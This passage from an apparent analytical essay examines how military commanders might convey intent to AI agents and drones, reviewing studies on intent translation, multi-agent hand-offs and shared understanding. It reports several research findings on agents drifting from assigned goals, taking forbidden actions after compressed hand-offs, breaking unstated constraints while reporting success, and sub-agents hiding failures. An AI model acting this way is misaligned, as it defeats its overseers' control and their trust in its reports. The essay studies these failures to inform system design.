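In the version limited to translation, the language model turns the commander's intent into instructions, and the drones are not really subordinates because they never receive the intent itself. The model might read that the brigade is protecting an evacuation and give the drones only a route, an altitude and a time to return. If a bus slid off the road beneath the drones, nothing in those instructions would lead them to respond.

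The department had not published any results by November 19, ten months after the launch. It said it would publish them when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). To find out whether the drones can act on a commander's purpose, the judges would have to disrupt the plan in mid-flight, cut off the operator and see what the drones did next. A demonstration in which drones carry out spoken orders would not show this.

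### Reduction to key tasks

Most small drones in Ukraine need a person to fly them, and jamming cuts the radio link between the two. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, proposes loading each drone before launch with key tasks from the commander's intent. When the drone loses the link, it would fall back on those tasks.

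His example is a search for enemy weapons. Before launch, the unit lists the weapons it most wants to destroy, in order of importance, and the areas where it expects to find them. A drone that has lost contact with its operator flies to each area in turn and uses object-recognition software to compare its video with the list. When it finds a match, it estimates the weapon's map position. The enemy has probably jammed GPS as well, so the drone relies on motion sensors and a map it builds from its surroundings. It then flies back toward where it lost the link, and on toward the operator, until it can send the position. The drone in the example doesn't fire, but Corbett acknowledges that other units probably will.

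Corbett calls key tasks the most important part of intent for this purpose because they are the easiest to turn into machine inputs, though he concedes that some don't translate easily either. In Army doctrine, however, key tasks apply to the force as a whole and are not tied to one course of action, and the commander states the purpose of the operation separately. Corbett's drone gets a list of places and objects that the unit has chosen, which is closer to a detailed order with a sensible procedure for a lost link than to commander's intent.

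For the bridge, the list might be:

1. Fly to points A, B and C on the approach road, in that order.
2. At each point, search the video for howitzers and rocket launchers.
3. On finding one, record its position and fly back until the link returns.
4. Send the position and wait for new orders.

A staff officer can read this in under a minute, run it in a simulator and predict fairly well what the drone will do. But suppose at hour 20, while the drone is out of contact, division moves the evacuation to another bridge upstream. Buses now pass beneath the drone on a different road, and it keeps searching A, B and C. A human scout who had heard the commander's paragraph would probably have followed the buses.

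This trade-off may be reasonable for a small drone with a short flight and few decisions to make, but it would be less reasonable for an agent that controls the brigade's fuel for two days.

Corbett would also use AI to extract tasks from written orders. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a planning system that uses text analysis to find the higher commander's intent and the tasks that an operation order specifies. A staff must also identify tasks that the order only implies, such as securing a route so that another unit can reach its objective, and the paper leaves these to the commander's judgment. Keeping the buses supplied with diesel is an implied task that the bridge paragraph doesn't mention, so a program that only extracts stated tasks will miss it.

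### Translation into goals and constraints

Armies were trying to write orders that computers could read long before they had language models. In the 1990s the main motive was to connect command systems to combat simulators, because otherwise people had to sit between the two and enter the orders by hand. Standard military messages already had fields that a computer could process, but commanders wrote their intent and priorities as free text. Researchers therefore developed battle management languages, which are formal languages for orders and reports. In the simplest form, an order states who does what, where, when and why. One of the bridge orders might look like this:

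| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | 1st Battalion |
| What | Delay the enemy |
| Where | Approach road |
| When | Hour 0 to hour 48 |
| Why | To enable Task 7, evacuation by bus |

The purpose is still recorded as a pointer to another task. A program can follow the pointer and infer that the delay is no longer needed once Task 7 is complete, but it can't infer that buses need diesel unless someone has entered that too.

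The designers of these languages knew about the problem. De Reus, de Krom and colleagues (2008), in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*, wanted a language that was unambiguous but still expressive enough to preserve the commander's intent. *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argued that military computers could not convey a commander's goals merely by exchanging entries in a standard data model, and proposed a grammar based on a linguistic theory. Making orders precise enough for these languages also took work. For an experiment in 2009, the Norwegian Army's Land Warfare Centre wrote a battalion order in ordinary text and graphics, which had to be elaborated and clarified before it could be put into a battle management language. France and Britain then ran the order in their simulators.

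Another approach is to train a model to translate a written strategy into goals and constraints for a planning program, as Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) did in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*. A goal is something the program should try to increase or decrease, and a constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. The program then looks for the plan that scores best on the goals while meeting every constraint.

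The researchers used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. They had 230 people place 14 troops each on maps where two opponents had already deployed. The players rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, from -100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints. They then described their strategy in their own words, using about 100 words on average. The researchers trained a small language model on the resulting 1,053 examples, holding back 30 for testing. The model got a goal right if it put the rating in the correct one of five equal bands. The researchers gave the same test, with instructions and one worked example, to 114 other people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

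| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did significantly better than both GPT-3.5 and people. GPT-3.5 is so far behind current models that its score is now only of historical interest, but the human result still matters. People who had read the whole strategy averaged fewer than two goals right, while guessing a band at random would get 1.2. Tambwekar and colleagues point out that players used the scale differently, so one player's 50 might be another's 80, which partly explains the low human score. The trained model had learned from a thousand examples of how players turned their wishes into numbers, so its higher score does not necessarily mean it understood strategy better.

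The test was also easier than interpreting a real order in one respect, because players chose their goals and constraints before writing the description and probably borrowed some of the wording. The study tested only the translation, and no agent played Risk using the goals and constraints the model inferred.

A planner's version of the bridge intent might be:

| Type | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal, weight 100 | Maximize the number of civilians across the river by hour 48 |
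| Goal, weight 60 | Maximize the time the enemy needs to reach the bridge |
| Goal, weight 40 | Minimize the brigade's losses |
| Constraint | Keep at least one lane open to buses at all times |
| Constraint | Keep enough diesel for the buses' next 12 hours |

Someone other than the commander had to choose these numbers, and so had to decide how much an hour of the evacuation was worth, which the paragraph had left open. Without seeing the table, the commander would be accepting that trade-off unknowingly. A commander who saw it might object that no gain in delay is worth leaving thirty people behind, and could then change the evacuation from a goal into a constraint. Someone must also decide what the first line counts. If the software counts bus crossings because passengers are harder to count, half-empty buses score as well as full ones.

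*How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that analyzes the language and grammar of a freely written intent and extracts the relevant information. The tool then gives a back-brief, a picture of how it interpreted the intent, so that the commander can check it. It also creates a computable measure of effectiveness, which a simulator could use to compare possible plans. Previously, someone had to program the intent by hand for each operation, which took up commanders' time.

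The researchers showed the results to platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood and liked being able to check it. Their reaction is encouraging for the map display, which may be the most useful part of the design because an officer can correct a wrong arrow without knowing how the software scores a plan. It is weaker evidence that the scoring works, because a platoon has only a few dozen soldiers and usually a fairly concrete job, and because a commander can recognize the right hill on a map without knowing whether the software has given it the right weight.

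*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft maneuvers, uses an ordinary language model to turn an operator's command into a partly completed mission specification. The model is instructed to fill in only the fields that the command explicitly supports and to leave the others blank. In the bridge example, it would leave blank a field for what to do if people are still waiting at hour 48, and the staff could ask the commander. This works only if the form's designer included that field.

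*OrbitTAMP* also faced the problem of establishing what an operator really intended, which had to be known to score the model. It started with the correct specification and used templates to generate the command from it. This made the right answer certain, but only because the commands contained no implicit intent, so the test left out most of what makes commander's intent difficult.

### Limits built into the system

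In the designs above, the agent receives a message and acts on it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, would instead build the commander's intent into how the system operates. They argue in Breaking Defense that human approval of a strike comes too late, because by the time an officer sees the request, software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the officer few real choices. They also reject requiring approval at each of those earlier steps, because it would be too slow.

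Their proposal, SYNTHComm for short, translates intent into constraints and weighting functions that apply continuously while the system runs. They describe an agent's behavior as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f stands for how quickly something changes. Commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives change slowly, so they are at the low end. Reactions to local events are at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part of the spectrum affects what the system does, depending on the mission, the conditions and the acceptable risk. Applying W to A gives S(f), the behavior that actually results. If this works like a sound filter, the formula is

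S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

so that a weight of 1 leaves a component as it is and a weight of 0 removes it. The filter would normally preserve the slow components and turn the fast ones up or down as conditions required.

In the bridge operation, the slow part would be that the evacuation comes first and lasts 48 hours. The fast part would include which radio band to jam this minute and which truck to refuel next. The weighting might let the jamming agent switch bands freely far from the town but restrict its switching near the bridge. In more ordinary engineering terms, the software would refuse to transmit on the dispatchers' band and would release only the diesel that exceeds the reserve for the buses. These limits would hold even if the agent misunderstood everything the commander had written, which is a considerable advantage over putting them in its instructions.

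The mathematics specifies much less than it appears to, because Annett and Giordano don't explain how to get from a sentence about civilians to a particular W. They also report no working system. The meanings of S(f) and f are inconsistent. For example, S(f) is the resulting behavior in the text but "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption. They plan to use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between true and false, to represent control that is partly human and partly automatic.

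A more basic difficulty is that speed of change is a poor guide to what serves the purpose. If a shell damages one lane of the bridge, the army trucks should stop at once, and this fast reaction serves the slowest-changing aim of the operation. Jamming a band that has just become busy is also a fast reaction, but it may defeat the same aim. To tell the two apart, a filter would need something like an understanding of the intent.

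Annett and Giordano accept that their design moves authority from decisions made during the operation to the design and calibration of the system. They would therefore extend responsibility to the system's architecture as well as individual decisions. But a brigade commander who takes over the bridge may be relying on limits that engineers set the previous year for a different kind of operation. If the dispatchers change their radio band at hour 20, the software will keep protecting the old one until someone updates it.

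### The work that language models have taken over

In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) foresaw much of this difficulty before language models could translate people's intent for machines. Alexander Kott was chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and David Alberts helped to distinguish "problem bounding" armies from "problem solving" ones. They observed that people are vague about what they intend and leave many assumptions unspoken, while machines need formal goals and priorities. They warned that people would find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as specific as the machines required. They also thought machines could not grasp unstated preferences.

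Language models now do most of the drafting. A commander no longer needs to learn a formal grammar or pay a programmer, because an off-the-shelf model can read an ordinary sentence and fill in the form. The form itself is still needed, however. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) concludes that commander's intent applies to machines, whereas an earlier assessment's answer was "yes and no". In its example, an autonomous ground vehicle works from a functional model of the mission and the intent, without a person's subjective understanding. But the paper adds that putting this into practice would require a machine-readable encoding of the vehicle's actions, its constraints and the intent itself.

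Filling in the form was also infuriating for a reason that better software does not remove. A field for how many soldiers to risk per hour of evacuation is hard to complete because the commander hasn't decided, and perhaps can't decide until hour 40. A language model can enter a plausible number, but the brigade's document then appears to record a decision that nobody made.

Kott and Alberts expected the machines' rigidity to have some benefit because it would expose inconsistent goals. A planning program given Lee's order to Ewell at Gettysburg would have needed a ranking of its two aims, taking the hill and avoiding a battle, and someone would have had to ask Lee for it. A language model can accept both aims, choose an interpretation and proceed, much as Ewell did. It can be instructed to ask when goals conflict, but it first has to detect the conflict. Some of the effort commanders once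 had to put into writing a precise order now has to go into checking how the model interpreted a vague one.

### What can be checked and what keeps the purpose

Suppose a bus breaks down on the bridge at hour 30, and the only tow truck nearby belongs to the artillery. An agent with a task list does nothing, because towing isn't on the list. Anyone who had read the list could have predicted this. A planner registers that the lane is closed and sends the tow truck if someone has entered it as a resource. Built-in limits may forbid taking vehicles from the artillery, which was a sensible precaution when the engineers wrote it. An agent with the commander's paragraph is the most likely to see that the bus matters more than the artillery's claim on the truck, but its behavior was also the hardest for the staff to predict at hour 0.

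A brigade could combine the forms. It could give each agent the paragraph, have the agent return a table of goals and constraints for the commander to correct, and put firm limits on the few actions that would be disastrous. This seems better than any of the four designs alone, and Nichols already does part of it in his basement. But the forms will sometimes conflict, so the staff has to decide in advance which prevails. If the limits always prevail, the tow truck stays with the artillery while the buses queue. If the agent may override a limit whenever it judges that the intent requires it, the limit is reliable only if the agent reads the intent correctly.

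## Whether intent survives being passed from agent to agent

The second half of the second premise is that the commander's intent arrives intact. The brigade commander speaks to the orchestrator, and the fuel agent reads only what the orchestrator sends it. If the fuel agent starts another agent to plan truck routes, that agent reads only what the fuel agent sends. Even a well-written intent may therefore be rewritten by software several times before it reaches the agent that moves the diesel.

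### What happens at a hand-off

In the usual design, the orchestrator writes a message for each subtask. A program then starts a sub-agent whose context, the text it works from, holds only its standing instructions and that message. The sub-agent may run dozens of searches and calculations, but it sends back only a short answer. Engineers isolate sub-agents because this lets the sub-agents work at the same time and because models tend to do worse as their context gets longer.

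Messages between an orchestrator and its sub-agents can go wrong in both directions. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with the same models working as orchestrators. The tasks were to find simple facts, such as the release years of books and the growth rates of countries. The single agent searched the web itself, while the orchestrator had to send each item to a fresh copy of the model that could search. One item was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that came out after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its sub-agent for the release year of a Lord Huron song with the same title, and the sub-agent gave the song's correct year, 2015. In another run, a sub-agent didn't report that it could not open a World Bank page, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

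The sub-agent that looked up the song followed its instructions exactly, as the fuel agent did at the bridge. Such errors were common enough to lower the orchestrators' scores. On facts from before the training data ended, single agents and orchestrators that had to delegate both averaged 77 percent. On later facts, single agents averaged 75 percent and orchestrators 66 percent. The orchestrators often filled gaps from memory. When GPT-5 told a sub-agent what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books and 6 percent for new ones.

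That is a bad sign for military use, since nearly everything that matters about a battle is newer than the model's training data. The result varied by model, though, and one of the four, a small Qwen model, did better with mandatory delegation in six of eight conditions. All four models are now well behind the best.

In a study of a wider range of work, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues read 150 records of agent teams closely to build a list of failure types, then labeled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The 14 types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment includes withholding information that other agents need and wandering from the task. It made up 37 percent of failures in an early version of the study, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent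 Systems* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to its own agents and found 32 percent. These figures are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a team loses sight of its goal.

### How losses add up

Suppose that each hand-off keeps the intent 95 percent of the time. In a chain of five, where each agent passes the intent to the next, it survives to the end with probability

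0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If an orchestrator instead briefs twenty agents directly, the chance that all of them keep the intent is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same calculation with a loss of 3 percent per hand-off, which gives a total loss of about 14 percent of the intent after five hand-offs and about 26 percent after ten.

Nobody has measured the 95 percent figure, and the formula treats hand-offs as independent, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model. In the extreme case, the copies always err together, so all twenty keep the intent 95 percent of the time. If half of each agent's 5 percent risk comes from a misreading that every copy shares, all twenty keep the intent about 58 percent of the time.

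Shared errors thus make an error-free run more likely than the simple sum suggests. But they make it less likely that one agent will catch another's mistake, so agreement among twenty copies is a poor test of whether they are right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In its model, some teams reach a ceiling beyond which more agents add no independent evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) suggests buying from several suppliers, because agents built on one or two models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system don't reveal.

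The formula also assumes that intent, once lost, is never recovered, but a sub-agent might notice that the message it received makes no sense and ask for clarification. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and attributed them less to first errors than to failures of repair, verification and agreement. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often teams recover.

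*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a large comparison by researchers at Google and MIT, reports that errors compounded less than simple arithmetic might suggest. Teams of agents failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that teams without a central check amplified errors 17-fold and teams with an orchestrator about fourfold, but those figures are estimates of extra work based on the agents' logs.

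### What to send a sub-agent

An orchestrator can send the subtask alone, add the commander's original words, or let every agent read everything.

| What the fuel agent reads | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Its subtask | Very little text, but the orchestrator has to foresee every conflict | It carries out the wrong task correctly |
| Its subtask and the commander's paragraph | 85 more words per agent, and more copies for an enemy to capture | It has the purpose but lacks a fact needed to apply it |
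| All orders, messages and results | Far more reading, and slower work | It picks up the habits of earlier agents |

The orchestrator could also summarize the commander's paragraph, which would be shorter and might seem just as good. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how rewriting affects a firm condition. In their invented office tasks, a reviewing agent found a condition that had to be met before work could continue, such as security approval before the company shared a document. Another model call wrote a hand-off, and a final agent used it to decide what to do, without seeing the underlying policy.

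When the condition reached the final agent unchanged, the agent never took the forbidden action. When the hand-off went through several rounds of compression, the condition lost its force in 97 percent of cases and the agent took the forbidden action in 32 percent. Hand-offs that left the approval for someone downstream to settle damaged the text less, but the agent took the forbidden action more often, in 61 percent of cases. The approval could still appear in the text, for example as a formality that need not hold up the deadline. In the bridge example, "keep the bridge fit for buses to cross" might similarly become "be aware of civilian traffic".

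Sun and colleagues then restored the full condition in 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged. The share of forbidden actions fell from 85 percent to zero. When they left out the label saying that work had to stop, 7 percent of actions were still forbidden, while leaving out any other single detail made no difference to the action. Telling the final agent to check its authorization worked nearly as well, but it left the hand-off wrong for whoever read it next.

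The 97 percent is not a rate to expect in a real headquarters, because the researchers designed the rewrites to make the condition harder to preserve and told the final agent that caveats alone need not stop it. An approval is also easier to pass on than a purpose, because it has either arrived or it hasn't. Still, the gap between copying and rewriting is so large that an armed force would be unwise to rely on the orchestrator to pass on the commander's words. An ordinary program can attach them, unchanged, to every message.

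This removes part of the compounding. The last agent in a chain of five now has the same text as the first, so if each agent reads the paragraph correctly 95 percent of the time, the last one has a 95 percent chance of doing so rather than 77. The chance that twenty agents working in parallel all read it correctly is still 36 percent. An agent far down the chain may also receive a subtask that an earlier agent has distorted and that now conflicts with the paragraph.

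The Army's rule that intent nests two levels up comes close to this arrangement. For the fuel agent, the two levels are the orchestrator and the brigade commander, but for the route-planning agent one step further down, the rule would reach only as far as the orchestrator. Human armies have good reason to stop at two levels, because people have to remember what they hear and briefings take time. Copying the 85-word paragraph takes software almost no time or computation, so every agent can receive it.

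Under the doctrine, each level also states the purpose in its own terms, which is another feature worth copying. A route planner with only the brigade's paragraph has to work out for itself how an evacuation bears on the order of vehicles on a side road. One line from the fuel agent, saying that the third truck carries diesel for the buses, would explain the connection. Rolls's proposal to attach a purpose to every subordinate's task would produce such lines. If an agent writes one wrongly, the original paragraph is beside it for comparison.

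### Why not share everything?

With full shared context, no agent has to guess what the fuel agent will need. The simplest objection is the amount of reading. If twenty agents each write 1,000 words an hour, each has to read 19,000 words an hour from the others, or 380,000 across the team. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the total.

A long shared history can also pull agents away from the goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents pursue one goal over a long run while their environment pushed them toward another. All the agents tended to drift more under such pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated that study's stock-trading test with newer models. The agents had to maximize profit for a fictional hedge fund while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All but the oldest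 model, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 steps.

Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued to drift in the same direction, although their instructions still stated the original goal. Some appeared to identify the right goal but still failed to pursue it well. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. At the bridge, an agent that takes over at hour 30 might read that its predecessors had let army trucks go ahead of buses ten times, and treat this as standard practice. The improvement since GPT-4o-mini suggests that newer models may resist better, but an armed force that runs cheap models alongside strong ones would recreate the conditions of this experiment.

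Context is shared most fully when a single agent does the whole job. Kim and colleagues tested when this works better than a team, using 260 combinations of model, task and team design with matched tools and computing budgets. Teams with an orchestrator scored 81 percent higher than single agents on financial analysis, where several agents can search different sources at once. They scored 50 percent lower on planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

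*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five team designs, giving each the same budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The single agents matched or beat the teams unless something impaired the single agent's use of its context. Small differences between designs deserve little weight, because Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

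None of these tasks was military, but they suggest how a brigade should divide work among agents. Several agents can easily split a search of five depots for diesel. One agent should probably handle both jamming radio signals along a road and keeping buses in radio contact, because the two jobs use the same airwaves.

### What a hand-off should contain

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out the fullest proposal in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that delegation has to transfer authority and responsibility as well as work. Before a sub-agent starts, the delegator should define its role, the resources it may use, how often it reports and what proof of competence it must show. The two should also settle how much freedom the sub-agent has and how someone will verify the result. A sub-agent that delegates further may pass on only the permissions that the smaller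 task requires.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on human organizations, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, the agents pass a slight misunderstanding down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge a request that is permissible but ambiguous in its context, or to ask a human about it.

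The paper proposes the framework without testing it, and the framework fits mission command imperfectly. Its definition of delegation includes clarity of intent, but its list of what the final specification must define omits the purpose. Under the framework, delegators should also keep splitting a task until someone can verify each piece. This makes individual reports more trustworthy, but it also encourages fragmentation. A program can check in seconds whether 4,000 liters of diesel reached the truck park, but it can't so easily check whether the families are getting away. A delegator that follows this rule will therefore tend to replace the question about the families with several like the one about diesel.

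A hand-off that keeps the framework's useful parts and adds the purpose might read:

- Task: keep the army's trucks fueled until hour 48.
- Reason: the trucks supply the battalion that is delaying the enemy.
- Authority: you may move any stock that the brigade controls.
- Reports: every two hours, and at once if anyone is about to run short.
- Questions: the brigade logistics officer.
- Commander's intent, version 1, issued at hour 0: the full paragraph, unchanged.

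The intent has a version number because it can change. If division moves the evacuation to another bridge at hour 20, twenty agents have an outdated paragraph. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that instructions a user has withdrawn can keep influencing an agent's work. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more outdated material. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised scores on another test from 0.367 to 0.467, but many failures remained. It would be safer for agents to read the intent from one central record at every step than to rely on their own copies, though an agent that loses its radio link would still have to work from the last version it received.

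Secrecy is another reason for caution. An enemy who captures the jamming agent's vehicle could find the brigade's purpose and its 48-hour limit stored there in plain language. The brigade might accept that risk for an agent in its own headquarters but send less information to one on the approach road.

### The bridge again

Suppose every agent now receives the commander's paragraph with its subtask. The fuel agent again finds the diesel near the bridge, which the stock record lists as held for the town's bus company. When the agent had only its subtask, it had no reason to act on that entry, because the brigade controls the stock and the trucks need fuel. Now it can infer from the paragraph that emptying the tank would stop the evacuation. It can leave the diesel where it is, look elsewhere and warn the logistics officer that the trucks may run short.

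The jamming agent receives the same 85 words. It finds enemy traffic on a radio band and has to decide whether to block the band. It has read that buses must keep crossing, and it may even infer that they have dispatchers who use radios, but it has read nothing about which band they use. It blocks the band and reports success. The buses have full tanks, but they stop as they did the first time because their dispatchers use the same band.

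*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, lists four kinds of failure at hand-offs: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The novel that turned into a song looks like referential drift, and attaching the user's original question might have prevented it. The jamming agent has a data gap, which the commander cannot close by rewriting the paragraph. A liaison officer may have written the frequency down that morning. An agent with full context could find the note if it is in a shared log, among the other 19,000 words of that hour, but no way of passing on the intent will help if the note is on a pad in the dispatch office.

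The paragraph does give the jamming agent a reason to ask which band the buses use before it transmits. Asking would take the brigade a minute or two. When GPT-5 delegated the search for the novel, it also lacked a fact and guessed.

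## Whether agents share the understanding the doctrine assumes

The jamming agent had the commander's 85-word paragraph and still stopped the buses. A signals officer might have done better with the same paragraph, because officers understand a great deal that isn't written in an order. The U.S. Army says, "Effective decentralized execution is not possible without shared understanding."

In the Army's account, shared understanding begins with schooling. Officers learn the same doctrine and professional vocabulary, which allows even units assembled at short notice to work together. Commanders add to it by training with their subordinates, walking the ground with them and talking frankly enough that a junior officer can contradict a senior one. This takes time, and the Army warns that shared understanding fades unless people keep talking. They need to understand what outcome they want, but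 they don't have to agree on a solution or even see the situation in quite the same way. *Meaningful Human Command* describes Australian doctrine as making the commander responsible for seeing that everyone understands the problem.

The proposal's third premise is that agents understand a statement of intent as a trained subordinate would. This understanding includes at least four kinds of knowledge, and officers acquire each in a different way.

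| What the subordinate understands | How an officer learns it | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The language and the doctrine | Schools, manuals, exercises | To "delay" an enemy is to trade ground for time, not to make a last stand |
| This commander | Working together, and asking | How many soldiers an hour of the evacuation is worth |
| The situation | Briefings, reports, looking around | Which radio band the dispatchers use |
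| What is at stake | Upbringing, profession, experience | Losing thirty trucks is bad, and leaving thirty people behind is worse |

Agents, like people, may understand some of what the doctrine assumes and not the rest, but their gaps differ from people's. A liaison officer from an allied army may know the doctrine but nothing about this commander. A bus driver who has never opened a manual may understand the situation at the bridge better than anyone on the staff.

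### Freestone's argument

In the Australian Army research paper *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone (2026) argues that armies should not command agents in ordinary language when much depends on the result. The argument has four steps.

1. Ordinary language is ambiguous and depends on context. People in a conversation may know exactly what "She didn't like those and we all know why" means, but nobody else can work it out.
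2. Armies manage this with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the listener repeats the message. For the rest, they rely on people who share their training and usually their nationality.
3. Machines lack that background. A commander's implicit intent is not in the words, so a machine cannot get it from them.
4. In serious matters, an agent that misunderstands only as often as a person does is still too risky. Armies should therefore keep agents to jobs such as summarizing and translating.

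Freestone contrasts ordinary language with programming languages, in which every expression has one meaning and the programmer spells out everything the machine needs. Ordinary language evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals, so it is suited to hinting and deceiving as well as informing. On this view, better models will not help much, because they will still have to work with the same language.

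Models handle one of the faults on Freestone's list, synonymy (the many ways of saying the same thing), better than the argument suggests. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by breaking 600 instructions into short, reworded pieces and giving models all the pieces at once as a list. The 15 models kept 95 percent of their scores on average, and some of the strongest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost nothing. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding an intent as responding alike to every wording of it and differently to a different intent. An agent can meet this definition and still be wrong, for example by always taking "everyone who wants to leave" to mean everyone already at the bus stop.

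Clearer language would not have saved the buses. The order "Keep the army's trucks running" was already about as unambiguous as an order can be, and the fuel agent obeyed it.

Shared background is also too weak a safeguard to support the argument. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment came from the same army and had the same doctrine as their superiors, but they did what their superiors expected only about half the time.

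That leaves the claim that machines lack the background, which depends on what machines can do. Many of Freestone's sources on agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems have overtaken several of the paper's statements:

- When a session ends, the model resets and forgets any terms the user has taught it. Agents can now keep notes between sessions and look them up, even if the model underneath stays the same.
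- Agents are nowhere near reliable enough to act for people on their own computers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that agents finished 77 percent of a set of practical computer tasks within five minutes when the instructions were complete. That is too low for a bridge full of civilians, but it is not "nowhere near".
- Agents that write code and try it at the first attempt may lose the user's intent on the way. They still may, but according to Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, Anthropic's models already write as much as 80 percent of their own code.

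Freestone's claim that models cannot resolve ambiguity was too strong even when it was made. But the evidence on how models handle incomplete orders is mixed, and some of it supports Freestone.

### Language and doctrine

Much of what officers are taught is in print. The Army's manual on mission command is free to download, and models learn from text like it, as well as from military history and a vast amount of ordinary writing about things like buses and radios. No one needs to tell a current model that buses run on diesel. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of military planning, assumes that models have already seen the doctrine.

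Other researchers test that knowledge directly. *SALUTE* (2026) generates questions from military texts, asking a model to explain a concept, the purpose of a unit, the steps of a process, or how a judgment depends on conditions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and reports what it calls critical gaps. A brigade that relies on an agent not to put ammunition trucks among the buses should therefore check that its particular model knows the rule.

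Knowing a rule when someone asks about it is also easier than remembering it in the middle of a job. Huang and colleagues tested what agents do when part of the instruction is unclear or missing. They took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. In the others, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models from 2026, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four different harnesses, a harness being the software that feeds a model its context and operates its tools. That made 20,160 runs, and these are the averages in percent:

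| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

An agent that doesn't know its goal usually fails to finish, and somebody is likely to notice. Ignorance of constraints is harder to notice because the agent still finishes as often as ever, though in this test it had broken a rule every time it finished. The fuel agent didn't know its constraints when it took the buses' diesel and reported success.

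The zero in the last row is too harsh. Nobody can follow an unstated rule without guessing it, and the test does not separate rules that a sensible newcomer would guess, such as leaving other people's credentials alone, from rules peculiar to one office. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. The result in the row above is harder to excuse because the agents were given a rule, although some of the wording was deliberately misleading. In one scheduling task, the instructions forbade using clearly secret material but described the tools that exposed it as resources for the job.

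A short statement of intent relies on its reader to fill in the prohibitions it leaves out, and these agents filled in few of them. A fairer military version of the test would leave out only what experienced officers fill in unprompted, and would also give officers the same orders.

### This commander

An agent could in principle learn more about a commander than a new staff officer, because it can read in full every order the commander has issued and every exercise record. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal agents still find the right evidence in earlier conversations as the history grows longer and the software compresses it. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found it at every stage on 76 of 100 items, while the performance of the open models tested declined much more.

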